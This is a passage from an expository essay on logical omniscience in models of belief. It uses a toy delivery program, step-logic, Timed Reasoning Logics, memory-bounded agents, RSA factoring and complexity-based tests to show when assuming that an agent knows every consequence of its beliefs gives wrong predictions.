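| Does it believe *a* at tick 0? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it believe *c* at tick 1? | Yes | No |
| Does it believe *d* at tick 3? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it ever believe *d*? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it believe at tick 2 that the van has broken down? | No | No |
| Which does it believe first, *b* or *d*? | Both at tick 0 | *b* |

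Predictions based on closure are correct about *a* at every tick, and about *b*, *c* and *d* from ticks 1, 2 and 3 onwards, respectively. They are also correct at every tick that the program doesn't believe the van has broken down, because the program can't derive anything outside the closure under its own rules. The prediction that the program will eventually believe *d* is correct as long as the program runs for three ticks, so a power cut after tick 1 would make it wrong.

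Suppose a customer asks about the five o'clock delivery, and the program replies "on time" unless it has *d* in memory. The modeller predicts a warning at every tick. The program gives one at tick 3, but at tick 1 it replies "on time", and the delivery is late. Rechecking the derivation would not reveal the modeller's error, because each step from the river to the delivery was valid.

The over-ascription ends at tick 3 only because nothing new has arrived. Suppose instead that a reading from a different river arrives every second tick, each with its own bridge, road and delivery. Each reading requires three inferences, but the program has time for only two before the next reading arrives. The number of over-ascribed beliefs is then 3 at tick 0, 4 at tick 2, 5 at tick 4 and 6 at tick 6, and it keeps growing, although the program could process any single reading in three ticks if no others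 arrived.

### Closing the present state or projecting from an earlier one

The modeller of the delivery program inspected the program's memory at every tick. She could instead have inspected it only at tick 0 and, at every later tick, ascribed to the program belief in everything that follows from what she found. Forecasters often have to use this second method because they can't inspect an agent's future memory.

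Cn(*X*) is everything the modeller's logic derives from a set of beliefs *X*, including *X* itself. Closing the present state gives *D*ₜ = Cn(*A*ₜ), and projecting forward from the initial state gives *D*ₜ = Cn(*A*₀).

A modeller who has read the agent's memory correctly and closes its present state under logical consequence can err only by ascribing beliefs the agent lacks. She can't miss a belief the agent has, because Cn(*A*ₜ) includes all of *A*ₜ. This is true even if her logic is quite unlike the agent's.

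Projection misses beliefs that come from later input, such as a sensor reading at tick 2, and beliefs that the agent reaches by rules the modeller has left out. It also wrongly ascribes consequences that the agent has not reached yet and beliefs that it has since lost. If the delivery program had room for only one fact and overwrote *a* with *b* at tick 1, a projection from tick 0 would still ascribe *a*. Closing the memory at tick 1 would not ascribe *a*, but it would still over-ascribe *c* and *d*.

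The methods give the same result if the agent receives no new input, forgets nothing and draws only conclusions that the modeller's logic allows. In that case *A*₀ is part of *A*ₜ, and *A*ₜ is part of Cn(*A*₀). If extra premises never remove a conclusion in that logic, then Cn(*A*₀) is part of Cn(*A*ₜ), which is part of Cn(Cn(*A*₀)). Closing a set a second time adds nothing, so Cn(Cn(*A*₀)) equals Cn(*A*₀), and Cn(*A*ₜ) must equal it too. The original delivery program meets these conditions, so the modeller would have made the same mistakes about it with either method.

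The choice of logic also matters, and a stronger logic doesn't always lead to more mistakes. Suppose a second modeller doesn't know the program's rules and applies classical logic only to the facts in memory. From *a* she derives endless tautologies, and compounds such as "the river is above 3 metres or it is Tuesday", but never *b*, *c* or *d*. The next table gives the number of mistakes about the four facts under each combination.

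| Method | Tick 0 | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the present memory under the program's rules | 3 over-ascribed | 2 over-ascribed | 1 over-ascribed | 0 |
| Project from tick 0 under the program's rules | 3 over-ascribed | 2 over-ascribed | 1 over-ascribed | 0 |
| Close the present memory under classical logic alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project from tick 0 under classical logic alone | 0 | 1 missed | 2 missed | 3 missed |

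Classical closure of the present memory gives no wrong answers to these four questions, but the modeller is only looking up what is already in the memory. She would be wrong at every tick about whether the program believes the compound about Tuesday. When she projects from tick 0, she also fails to predict the warning about the late delivery, which she could have predicted using the program's own rules.

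### Conditions for safe closure

Alechina and Logan offer something that a modeller can check before any test runs, by reading the program and thinking about what the model is for. They argue that if an agent answers queries or chooses actions depending on its beliefs, assuming closure is safe only under two conditions:

1. The modeller closes the beliefs under the agent's real internal logic, or under the query-answering algorithm that its program runs. The agent can then actually derive the consequences she ascribes.
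2. The model can use a fairly coarse grain of time, and the modeller can reasonably expect the agent's deductions to finish within a finite and fairly short period.

Using the wrong logic causes permanent errors. Suppose the delivery program starts with the single belief that the bridge is not under water. With the rule from *a* to *b* as an extra premise, classical logic derives that the river is not above 3 metres. The program derives nothing, because it applies its rules only from premise to conclusion and no rule has "the bridge is not under water" as its premise. A modeller who uses classical logic will therefore ascribe a belief about the river that the program won't form, however long it runs.

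Errors caused by slow reasoning may disappear with time, so whether they matter depends on when the modeller needs to know the program's beliefs. Suppose a tick lasts ten milliseconds. If she samples the program once a minute, her first sample comes 6,000 ticks after the river reading, and closure describes the memory exactly. But if she needs to know whether a message sent 15 milliseconds after the reading will contain a warning, closure gives her the wrong answer.

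Much of the early work on limited reasoners modelled the agent's logic but ignored the time reasoning takes. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) criticised Kurt Konolige's work on these grounds. His agents could have almost any rules of inference, but they held all the beliefs those rules yield, with no account of the effort involved. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis made a similar criticism of Levesque and of Fagin and Halpern, whose agents may fail to notice a contradiction but draw their conclusions instantaneously. They thought that, with very few exceptions, researchers had kept the idea of a "final" state of reasoning and only reduced the number of conclusions it contained.

 

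The textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, describes a related approach called algorithmic knowledge. Each agent has some data and an algorithm, and it knows *φ* if the algorithm outputs "yes" for *φ*. The modeller therefore uses the agent's own procedure to determine what it knows. But Alechina and Logan point out that the model treats the computation as instantaneous and leaves it out of the system's sequence of states. This matters much more for a program that spends an afternoon searching for a proof than for one that looks up an address in a millisecond.

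A modeller with a copy of the agent's program may not need to assume closure. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) treats the step from what an agent has explicitly learned to its further beliefs as a finite computation, without specifying the mechanism. It shows that if the mechanism meets certain constraints, one can reason soundly about the agent's beliefs by simulating it. The modeller can run the copy on her question, but she still has to work out when the original would reach the same answer, particularly if her computer is faster.

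Alechina and Logan present their conditions as necessary for safety, but they are not quite sufficient. For the program that receives a new river reading at every second tick, closure is wrong at every tick, even though the modeller uses the program's real rules and it can process any single reading quickly. To rule this case out, she has to ask whether the program finishes its work on the whole stream of input before she samples it. The criterion based on pairs also allows some ascriptions that the conditions rule out. Ascribing the compound about Tuesday to the delivery program is a mistake about its logic, but it is harmless if no prediction depends on that compound.

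### Reasoning that never finishes

Some programs never reach a final state that closure could describe. Alechina and Logan describe an agent that repeatedly applies if-then rules containing arithmetic expressions to its stored facts, and this process may never terminate. For example, suppose a program starts with the fact that 0 is a number, has the rule "if *n* is a number, so is *n* + 1", and fires it once a second. After an hour it has 3,601 beliefs. The closure of its beliefs under that rule contains infinitely many, and using longer time steps doesn't remove the mismatch, because infinitely many are still missing after a year.

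Alechina and Logan conclude that assuming closure is unsafe here, even under the agent's own logic, because the agent will never actually derive some of the consequences. With unlimited memory, the counting program would eventually reach any given number. But if a program has a second rule and the counting rule always goes first, the second rule might never fire.

Their remedy is a timeout that matches the model's time step. If the modeller samples the agent every ten minutes, she can treat its beliefs as closed under ten minutes of rule-firing. The counting program fires its rule 600 times in ten minutes, so at the first sample she correctly ascribes to it the numbers from 0 to 600. But three minutes after the start, the program has reached only 180, so the same ascription includes 420 numbers too many.

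The modeller also has to count the ten minutes of reasoning from the previous sample. If she adds ten more minutes of reasoning to the memory at the first sample, she credits the program with the numbers up to 1,200, which it won't reach until the second sample. Ordinary closure avoids this risk because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once.

With a timeout, the beliefs we ascribe to an agent depend on the speed of its machine, and it can be hard to tell what the agent will have concluded when time runs out. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) describes a way to limit effort by levels instead. Level 0 contains only what is explicitly in the agent's knowledge base, and each higher level adds conclusions drawn from the level below. The paper recommends levels over stopping a classical reasoner after a fixed time, on the grounds that levels are easier to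 understand and explain, and that low levels should take fairly little computation and still be enough for the average problem a person or robot faces in a day. These are good reasons to build an agent with levels, but they don't justify using levels to model an existing program that actually stops after ten minutes.

Alechina and Logan say it is arguably safest to assume no closure and to represent each inference as a separate transition of the system. A modeller who wants to keep possible worlds can instead add a delay to them, as *Logical Omniscience and the Cost of Deliberation* (Alechina and Logan, 2001) does.

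### Programs that only check for *p* or "not *p*"

Alechina and Logan exempt programs that only check whether they believe *p* or believe "not *p*", provided that the ascribed beliefs about *p* are correct. They argue that the extra beliefs don't affect such a program's choices. This argument works in most cases, but it fails for one program that their account allows.

Logicians call a basic proposition or its negation a literal. In Alechina and Logan's account, the beliefs that a modeller reads from an agent's memory are all literals. Suppose that the memory contains a consistent set of literals *S*, so that no proposition appears in it along with its negation. Classical logic then derives no new literal from *S*:

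1. Take any literal *m* that is not in *S*.
2. Make every literal in *S* true, which is possible because *S* is consistent.
3. Make *m* false as well. This could conflict with *S* only if *m* itself were in *S*, and it isn't.
4. There is therefore a way for everything in *S* to be true while *m* is false, so *S* does not entail *m*.

Closure adds tautologies and compound sentences, which the program never checks for. The derived set and the memory agree on every literal, so assuming logical omniscience is harmless by the criterion above. The proof depends on the modeller using logic alone. If she adds the premise that any temperature above 20 °C is warm, she can derive "it is warm" from a memory that contains only "the temperature is 26 °C", and the program may not have that literal.

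Assuming logical omniscience can give wrong predictions when the agent's memory is inconsistent. The agent with one thermometer in the sun and another in the shade believes both that it is warm and that it is not warm, and every sentence follows from that pair in classical logic. Suppose its obstacle detector has also just failed, leaving it with no belief about obstacles. It is programmed to turn right if it believes there is an obstacle to the left, drive on if it believes there isn't, and stop if it believes neither. Classical closure ascribes both beliefs to the agent, so the modeller predicts that it will both turn right and drive on. It actually stops, because it has neither belief.

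The claim requires the ascription to be correct with respect to *p*, and whether the claim is true depends on what this requirement covers. If it covers only what the modeller reads from memory, the robot is a counterexample, since she read the memory perfectly. If it covers the beliefs she ascribes after closure, the claim is true but of little use, because to apply it she would already have to know that closure had introduced no mistake about *p*.

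The contradiction about the weather causes no wrong predictions if the program tests only whether it is warm. The memory and the closed set both contain "it is warm" and "it is not warm", so they agree on everything the program tests. If the program also tests a second proposition, they can disagree, because a contradiction classically entails everything. The closed set therefore contains the second proposition and its negation, whether or not the memory does. A modeller can assume classical closure for literals once she has established that the memory never contains a proposition together with its negation at the times on her list.

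## Predictions about what an agent believes at a given time

If we assume that the delivery program believes everything it can derive from its beliefs using its own rules, we correctly predict that it will come to believe *d*, that the five o'clock delivery will be late, but we wrongly predict that it already believes *d* when a customer asks at tick 1.

A derivation of *d* from the program's memory shows only that some sequence of the program's rules leads to *d*. To come to believe *d*, the program must also keep running, eventually pick the right rules, and keep each premise in memory until it has used it. It believes *d* now only if it has already done all of this. The harmlessness criterion assigns a time to every belief the modeller asks about, so she needs a model in which reasoning takes time. Logicians have built several such models, which differ in how much of the reasoning they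 represent.

### Belief after some reasoning

The smallest change is to weaken what closure promises. Ho Ngoc Duc did this in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient, Agents* (1997), by adding an operator ⟨F⟩ that means "after some course of reasoning by the agent". Closure under believed implication then becomes:

> If the agent knows *p* and knows "if *p* then *q*", then ⟨F⟩ (the agent knows *q*).

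Duc treats logical truths the same way. His agents can come to know any of them by reasoning, but the logic doesn't imply that they already know any, so the agents are competent without being logically omniscient.

For longer arguments, Duc also has to assume that agents keep what they know while they think. Suppose the student can infer *q* now and will later need both *q* and *p* to infer *r*. If she has forgotten *p* by then, she can't infer *r*. The assumption has to be limited to facts that her thinking doesn't change, because a student who knows that she hasn't yet settled sentence fourteen loses that knowledge by settling it.

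Duc's logic implies that the student can come to know the right answers to all twenty exam questions. That is much more plausible than the claim that she knows them when she sits down, but it doesn't help predict her mark, because a statement with ⟨F⟩ can be true whether the reasoning would take a minute or a century. It also requires only that some course of reasoning would give her the answers, and she may spend the hour on a different one.

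### Adding a delay

Alechina and Logan added time steps to the model in papers from 2001, 2002 and 2009. Jamroga and Tabatabaei, in *Accumulative Knowledge Under Bounded Resources*, describe the idea as delayed belief, in which the agent reasons perfectly in some decidable logic but derives the consequences of its beliefs only after a delay. In one version, the agent derives all the consequences at the next time step, and in another it derives at most one per step.

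The table applies both versions to the delivery program. It uses the program's rules as the logic and assumes that the agent never idles while it has something to derive.

| Tick | What the program believes | All consequences at the next tick | One consequence per tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| 1 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a* and one of *b*, *c*, *d* |
| 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a* and two of *b*, *c*, *d* |
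| 3 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |

A modeller who assumes that all the consequences arrive at the next tick makes three mistakes, one about *c* at tick 1 and two about *d* at ticks 1 and 2. Under ordinary closure, the modeller makes six. The delay removes the three mistakes at tick 0 but none of the later ones. If a server always finishes its reasoning within a second, a modeller who sets the tick at one second would make no mistakes.

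If one consequence arrives per tick, the model never contradicts the program, but it allows the program to believe *d* at tick 1, before *b* and *c*, which the program's rules make impossible. This version counts conclusions, not the steps that lead to them, so a theorem with a forty-page proof can be the single conclusion that arrives at tick 1. If the logic is classical, there are also infinitely many tautologies to derive, so an agent that gains one belief per tick might never reach the one the modeller cares about.

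Jamroga and Tabatabaei see an advantage in delayed belief because it can describe an agent that doesn't yet know something but can find it out. But they object that the approach has no measure of resources, so the modeller can't use it to work out what the agent would believe with more resources.

### What happens between one tick and the next

To get the order right, the model has to include the agent's actual rules. Alechina, Logan and Mark Whitsey did this in 2004 with a family of systems called Timed Reasoning Logics. For each agent *i* and each tick *t*, the model has a finite set of sentences *A*(*i*, *t*), which are the agent's beliefs at that tick. Two functions produce the next set:

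- The inference function takes the agent's current beliefs and returns the ones its reasoning leaves it with at the next tick, including any old beliefs it keeps.
- The observation function returns what the agent learns from outside at a given tick, such as a new river reading.

In symbols, *A*(*i*, *t* + 1) = inf(*A*(*i*, *t*)) ∪ obs(*i*, *t* + 1).

Every sentence in a derivation has a label that gives the agent and the time. Modus ponens, the rule that takes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*, becomes:

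> From (*i*, *t*): *p* and (*i*, *t*): *p* → *q*, derive (*i*, *t* + 1): *q*.

If the delivery program's rules are included among its beliefs, the modeller can derive that it believes *b* at tick 1, *c* at tick 2 and *d* at tick 3. She can't derive that it believes *b* at tick 0, because no rule leads from a premise to a conclusion with the same time. Keeping an old belief also requires a rule, which takes (*i*, *t*): *p* to (*i*, *t* + 1): *p*. If the modeller leaves that rule out, the program believes *b* at tick 1 but no longer believes *a*.

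Alechina, Logan and Whitsey proved that one such logic, for statements about what agents believe at given ticks, is complete and decidable. This is partly because later ticks can't affect earlier ones. There may be no general procedure for determining whether a sentence will ever follow from an agent's beliefs, but if the inference function is computable and always returns a finite set, applying it forty times gives the agent's beliefs at tick 40.

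This can still take impossibly long, since the worst-case bound on the work is a tower of exponentials. A program that forms a new sentence from every subset of its current beliefs turns *n* beliefs into about 2ⁿ. If it starts with ten beliefs, it has about a thousand after one tick and more than 10³⁰⁰ after two. Programs that only apply a fixed list of rules to a fixed list of facts stay far below this bound.

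### The order in which rules fire

The inference function also has to reflect the agent's reasoning strategy, meaning its policy for choosing which inference to make next and what to keep in memory. Several rules often match the facts in memory at once. Some programs fire only one of them per cycle, usually the one with the highest priority. Others fire every matching rule once per cycle, or keep firing rules within a cycle until nothing new appears.

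Suppose the delivery company adds *k* rules that also have *a* as their premise. When the river is above 3 metres, these rules imply that the website needs a new map, that the river authority wants a report, and so on. None of these conclusions is relevant to the five o'clock delivery, but the company gives all *k* rules priority over the original three.

| Strategy | Tick at which the program first believes *d* | *k* = 0 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 100 |
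|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule per cycle | *k* + 3 | 3 | 8 | 103 |
| Every matching rule once per cycle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All rules until nothing new appears | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the one-rule strategy, the program spends one tick on each of the *k* irrelevant rules before it derives *b*, so *b* arrives at tick *k* + 1, *c* at *k* + 2 and *d* at *k* + 3. When every matching rule fires once per cycle, *b* arrives at tick 1 along with all the irrelevant conclusions, and *d* arrives at tick 3. Firing rules until nothing new appears gives the same result as the delay logic in which all consequences arrive at the next tick.

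A tick can last longer under one strategy than under the other, so the table doesn't show that the one-rule strategy is slow. Suppose the program runs on one processor, each firing takes a millisecond, and nothing else takes any time. With 100 irrelevant rules, both strategies reach *d* after 103 milliseconds, because the second needs 101 firings in its first tick and one in each of the next two. If the company moves the irrelevant rules to the bottom of the list, the one-rule program reaches *d* after 3 milliseconds, while the other still takes at least 101, because it can't start its second tick until it has finished the first.

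A modeller who doesn't know the rule priorities can still set limits on what the agent believes. Jago, in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, describes an agent that fires one rule per cycle, where nothing determines which matching rule it chooses. His model is a branching graph of states in which each arrow stands for one firing. The modeller can then ask what the agent can believe after *n* cycles (on some path) and what it must believe (on every path).

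Jago's example is a shop's program that starts with three facts: an iBook is a product, sunglasses are a product, and Jones has spent over 1,000. One rule makes anyone who has spent that much a premium customer, and another gives premium customers 10 per cent off any product. At the first cycle, the program can derive only that Jones is a premium customer. At the second, it can derive either the discount on the iBook or the discount on the sunglasses, and at the third it derives the other. So it may believe in the iBook discount after two cycles and must believe in it after three. Even a modeller who knows every rule and fact can't predict which discount the program will believe in after two cycles.

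The same method shows that the delivery program can't believe *d* before tick 3 and must believe it by tick *k* + 3, whatever the priorities are.

Jago also proves that his agent's beliefs converge. If two runs start from the same state and go through the same number of cycles, they can both continue to states in which the agent has the same beliefs. This is because firing a rule never removes a belief, so a rule that could have fired earlier can still fire later, unless the agent has already reached the rule's conclusion another way. If the agent's reasoning eventually ends, the order in which it reasons affects when it believes something but not whether it ever will.

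### Running out of memory

Convergence fails as soon as the agent has to forget. Suppose a program has room for two facts. It starts with *a*, and it has three rules, which don't take up any of this room:

- From *a*, derive *b*.
- From *a*, derive *c*.
- From *b* and *c* together, derive *d*.

At each tick, the program fires the first rule on the list whose premises are in memory and whose conclusion isn't. When both memory slots are full, the conclusion has to replace one of the two facts. The table shows the results of always overwriting the older fact and of always overwriting the newer one.

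| Tick | Overwriting the older fact | Overwriting the newer fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | *a* |
| 1 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| 2 | *b*, *c* | *a*, *c* |
| 3 | *c*, *d* | *a*, *b* |
| 4 | *c*, *d* | *a*, *c* |

If the program overwrites the older fact, it derives *d* at tick 3. By then it has lost *a* and *b*, so it believes *d* without believing everything it derived *d* from, and no rule can fire again. If it overwrites the newer fact, it never derives *d*, because it keeps deriving *b* and *c* in turn, each time overwriting one with the other.

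The two versions have the same rules, starting fact and amount of memory, but even the cautious prediction that the program will eventually believe *d* is true of only one of them. A third memory slot would let both versions reach *d* at tick 3. But the version that overwrites its newest fact would replace *d* with *c* at tick 4, derive *d* again at tick 5, and keep alternating, so it would believe *d* only at odd ticks from tick 3 onward.

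Researchers have automated this kind of check. In *Verifying space and time requirements for resource-bounded agents*, Bertoli, Ghidini and Serafini (2007) define an agent's effective reasoning capability as its ability to infer facts that follow from its knowledge base within given limits of space and time. They encode the agent as a system of states and transitions, then use a planning program to find out whether it can reach a state in which it believes the conclusion. In their experiments, the length of the deduction varied with the size of the memory. In *Model-checking memory requirements of resource-bounded reasoners*, Albore, Bertoli and colleagues (2006) had also counted the memory an agent needs for backtracking, when it tries one line of argument and has to return to an earlier point. They found that working out how much memory the agent needs may not be trivial, even for simple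 problems.

An agent that is short of memory can discard an intermediate result and derive it again later, which takes more ticks. But a search for reachable states shows only what an agent can do. If the search leaves open which fact to overwrite, it will find a three-tick route to *d* for the two-slot program, and the modeller may conclude that the program will take it. To predict her program's behaviour, she must build its overwriting policy into the transitions.

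### Beliefs that come and go

Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991), in *Memory, Reason, and Time*, began with a similar limit on memory. They built a simulated robot whose short-term memory is a queue, so new facts push out the oldest ones. The robot needed at least eight places in the queue to behave effectively on a range of tasks, and adding more did not help.

One example limits the queue to four places. The robot starts with the fact that Tweety is a bird. At the first cycle it recalls from long-term memory that birds fly, and at the second it infers that Tweety flies. It then recalls that flying things have wings, and at the fourth cycle it infers that Tweety has wings. That conclusion pushes "Tweety is a bird" out of the queue and into a separate store of past facts. Whether the robot still believes that Tweety is a bird depends on whether the modeller counts this store among its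 beliefs, and she should decide that before testing any prediction.

The same researchers compared the usual approach in logic to examining a "final tray" of theorems without asking when or how each one arrived. Their alternative was step-logic, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had introduced in the 1980s. At each step, the agent draws every immediate conclusion from its beliefs at the previous step, and it keeps an old belief only if a rule requires it.

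In the most ambitious version, the agent can reason about the time and about its own ignorance. At step 5 it believes "it is now step 5", and it drops this belief at step 6. It can also notice at one step that it lacked a belief at the step before. The agent makes such observations only about sentences that already occur somewhere in its beliefs, which keeps the number of observations finite.

Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues apply this to a puzzle by the computer scientist Robert Moore. People who don't know of a brother conclude that they have none, because they would know if they had one. The step-logic agent has a general rule that if it did not know at the previous step that it has a brother, it has no brother. In the hardest case, the agent also starts with two beliefs that together imply that it has a brother, for instance that its parents have two sons and that, if so, it has a brother,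 but it hasn't yet drawn that conclusion.

| Step | What the agent believes about a brother |
|---|---|
| 0 | Its parents have two sons; if so, it has a brother |
| 1 | It has a brother; it did not know this at step 0 |
| 2 | It has a brother; it has no brother |
| 3 | It has a brother; it has no brother; these two beliefs conflicted at step 2 |
| 4 | It has a brother |

(The table leaves out the general rule, the time, and beliefs that simply carry over from step 0.)

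At step 1 the agent correctly observes that it did not know about a brother a moment earlier, and at step 2 the general rule leads it to the wrong conclusion that it has no brother. By step 3 it has noticed the conflict, so it doesn't carry either belief over to step 4. It then infers the true belief again from the fact that there are two sons. It can't infer the false one again at step 4, because that would require it not to have known about a brother at step 2, when it did know.

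"The agent will come to believe that it has no brother" is therefore a true prediction at step 0, but someone who relied on it at step 4 would be wrong. Classical closure does worse, because the contradiction at step 2 means the modeller cannot predict the recovery. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues admit that their way of resolving the conflict won't generalise as far as they would like. Their method works here because the mistaken belief depends on an observation that goes out of date. If two contradictory beliefs both had lasting support, they would reappear.

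### Reasoning against a deadline

An agent that can tell the time can also notice that time is running out. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues chose the story of Nell and Dudley as their model problem. Nell is tied to a railway track, and Dudley has to save her before the train comes. In the 1990s, Madhura Nirkhe, Sarit Kraus, Miller and Perlis worked on such problems using active logic, which developed from step-logic. Their planner counts the time it spends planning against the deadline.

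Suppose Nell is tied to a railway track and a train will arrive at tick 10. Dudley needs four ticks to work out a plan to free her, five to run to the track and three to untie her. The plan follows from what he believes at the start, so a modeller who assumes closure predicts that he will set off at tick 0 and free her at tick 8. In fact he sets off at tick 4 and could not free her until tick 12, after the train arrives.

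Dudley can make the same mistake about himself. If he judges at tick 0 that eight ticks of work will fit into ten, and never rechecks, he will run towards a rescue that can't succeed. Suppose instead that he tracks the time as an active-logic planner does. By tick 2 he has estimated that running and untying will take eight ticks, and that finishing the plan will take two more. Since 2 + 2 + 8 is 12, he gives the plan up. He thinks for one tick about the signal lever next to him, spends four pulling it, and stops the train at tick 7. If we assumed closure, we would again get his actions wrong, because we would predict that he runs.

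In step-logic, every rule fires at every step, so keeping track of the time never delays another inference. On a machine that fires one rule per cycle, each look at the clock takes a cycle that Dudley could have used to work on the plan. A modeller who bases her predictions on active logic should check whether her machine fires every rule at each step or only one.

### Believing "*p* and *q*" without believing "*q* and *p*"

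All these models except the delay logics record beliefs as sentences. "It is raining and it is cold" is a different sentence from "it is cold and it is raining", so the models allow an agent to believe the first and not the second, which seems absurd. Jago quotes critics who complain more generally that such models merely represent knowledge without modelling it and give us very little insight into it.

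Some agents do believe "*p* and *q*" without believing "*q* and *p*". A program that compares queries with its stored sentences character by character will answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second if it has stored only the first. A model that ruled this out would predict the wrong answer. The problem doesn't arise for Jago's rule-based agents, which believe only rules, basic propositions and negations of basic propositions, and so have no conjunctions to reverse.

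People are a hard case for the possible-worlds model. Anyone who accepts one of the two sentences about the weather will accept the other at once. The model predicts this, but only by assuming that an agent who believes a sentence also believes every sentence logically equivalent to it, even when the equivalence would take her a week to check.

The modeller can add only the easy inference. She could give the agent a rule that reverses conjunctions, and either let it take a tick or treat it as instantaneous. This becomes impractical with longer conjunctions, since ten conjuncts have 3,628,800 possible orders and the rule would eventually fill the agent's memory with all of them. It is better to change the translation from the agent's internal state to its beliefs, so that any order of the same conjuncts counts as the same belief. The model can then sort the conjuncts in each conjunction alphabetically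 before it compares conjunctions.

This builds a little closure back into the model, and the modeller has to decide where to stop. For people, it is usually safe to build in reversing a conjunction. But the doctor hesitated over an equivalent way of saying that every guest who drank fell ill, which shows that other equivalences take time. For those, the modeller should have the agent make the inference and count the ticks it takes.

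Critics also say that a bare list of sentences has no interesting logical properties. Alechina and Logan accept this and say it is intentional, because the properties of an agent's beliefs should come from its architecture and program. For example, Jago proves his convergence theorem from the fact that his agents fire rules and never forget. The theorem is rightly false of the two-slot program, which does not meet both conditions.

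## Consequences that no agent could feasibly compute

To predict when the delivery program will believe *d*, a modeller needs to know its rules, its reasoning strategy and the size of its memory. Often a modeller knows none of these things about an agent. A cipher designer, for example, wants to predict what an eavesdropper will find out but can't inspect the eavesdropper's computer. She may still be able to show that a certain conclusion takes more computing than any machine could do in the time available. In that case the eavesdropper hasn't drawn the conclusion, whatever his rules are, and a model that ascribes it to him is wrong.

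### Factoring and secret messages

A logically omniscient agent who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes that 3233 is the product of the primes 53 and 61, because this follows from the axioms. An ordinary agent can work this out too, by dividing 3233 by each prime in turn. This finds 53 at the sixteenth attempt and takes a minute or so with a calculator.

Now suppose the number is the product of two primes with 309 digits each. The omniscient agent still knows its factors. Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, point out that if an agent knows whatever holds in every state it can't distinguish from the actual one, then an agent that has *n* always knows the prime factors of *n*, because *n* determines them. A real agent who tried each prime in turn would have to try more than 10³⁰⁵ primes. At a billion billion a second, this would take over 10²⁸⁷ seconds,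 and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Much faster methods exist, but cryptographers choose numbers long enough that even the fastest methods they know are infeasible.

The RSA cipher, which dates from the 1970s, relies on this. With the small number, it works as follows.

1. The receiver picks the primes 53 and 61 and keeps them secret. She publishes their product, 3233, and a second number, 17.
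2. The sender writes his message as a number, say 65. He raises it to the power 17, divides by 3233 and sends the remainder, 2790.
3. The receiver uses her primes to calculate 52 × 60 = 3120. She then looks for a number that, multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120, leaves a remainder of 1. One such number is 2753.
4. She raises 2790 to the power 2753 and divides by 3233. The remainder is 65.

Suppose an eavesdropper on an RSA-encrypted message sees the public modulus 3233, the public exponent 17 and the ciphertext 2790. The message follows logically from these numbers, so a modeller who assumes logical omniscience predicts that he will read it. She must make the same prediction when the modulus has 617 digits, and so conclude that all such ciphers are useless. The four-digit version is useless because 3233 is easy to factor, but she can't distinguish it from the 617-digit version, which no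 known method can feasibly break, because her model ignores the computation needed to recover the message.

Someone predicting the eavesdropper's beliefs needs to know a little about his history before concluding that he has no belief about the factors. The receiver couldn't factor a 617-digit number either, but she knows the factors of her own number because she started with the primes and multiplied them. Fischer and Zuck use the term "accidental knowledge" for cases where an agent happens to have the answer already. The argument also depends on what machines exist, since a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly.

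The calculations in a card game are usually small. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cath hold one card each, and the cards are red, green and blue. Ann has red, so there are two possible deals. When Bob truthfully says that his card isn't green, only one deal is left, and Ann knows that Cath has green. A modeller who assumes that Ann knows every logical consequence of what she knows about the three cards will nearly always be right.

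The rules of chess are simple enough for a child to learn, and they determine whether White has a strategy that never loses. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) compares chess with noughts and crosses. A logically omniscient player would find both games equally easy. An average adult can remember whether the first player in noughts and crosses has a strategy that never loses, but when the paper was published, no person or computer had found such a strategy for White in chess.

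### A test for theories of knowledge

Artemov and Kuznets developed a general test from examples like these. It applies to a theory of knowledge, meaning a logic with a system of proofs in which some formulas, the knowledge assertions, mean "the agent knows *F*". (They use "knowledge" to cover belief as well.) A formula is valid if the theory proves it. The test compares the length of a knowledge assertion with the length of a proof:

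A theory passes if there is a polynomial *P* such that, for every valid assertion *A* of the form "the agent knows *F*", the theory has a proof of *F* no longer than *P*(|*A*|), where |*A*| is the length of *A*.

A polynomial is an expression such as *n*² or 5*n*³. For an assertion of *n* = 100 symbols, a limit of *n*³ allows a proof of up to a million symbols, which a computer can check in a moment. The exponential limit 2ⁿ would allow more than 10³⁰ symbols. By convention, computer scientists count polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible.

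A theory that passes is not logically omniscient in the sense the test is meant to detect. But a short proof may exist that no one can find, so a stronger test in Artemov and Kuznets (2009), *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, requires a fixed procedure that takes any valid *A* and finds a proof of *F* in a number of steps polynomial in |*A*|.

Artemov and Kuznets measure the proof against the assertion and not against *F* itself because merely stating Fermat's Last Theorem helped nobody to know that it was true. The computer-checked proof of the four colour theorem, by contrast, comes with a long expression from which another computer can rebuild the proof. A theory accounts for the effort needed to know something if its agents have to write out something like that expression, but not if they can just put "I know that" in front of the theorem.

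Ordinary modal logic, the logic of Hintikka's possible worlds, adds just one symbol. It writes "the agent knows *F*" as □*F*, and in the usual logics of knowledge □*F* is valid exactly when *F* is. Artemov and Kuznets show that such a logic almost certainly fails:

1. Suppose it passes. Then every valid *F* has a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of *F*.
2. Anyone who guessed the proof could check it quickly. Problems in which every "yes" answer has a short, quickly checkable certificate make up the class NP, so "Is *F* valid?" would be in NP.
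3. The logic contains every tautology built from "and", "or" and "not". Recognising these is as hard as any problem in the class coNP, in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. (To show that a formula isn't a tautology, one row of its truth table is enough.)
4. Every problem in coNP would therefore be in NP, and the two classes would be the same.

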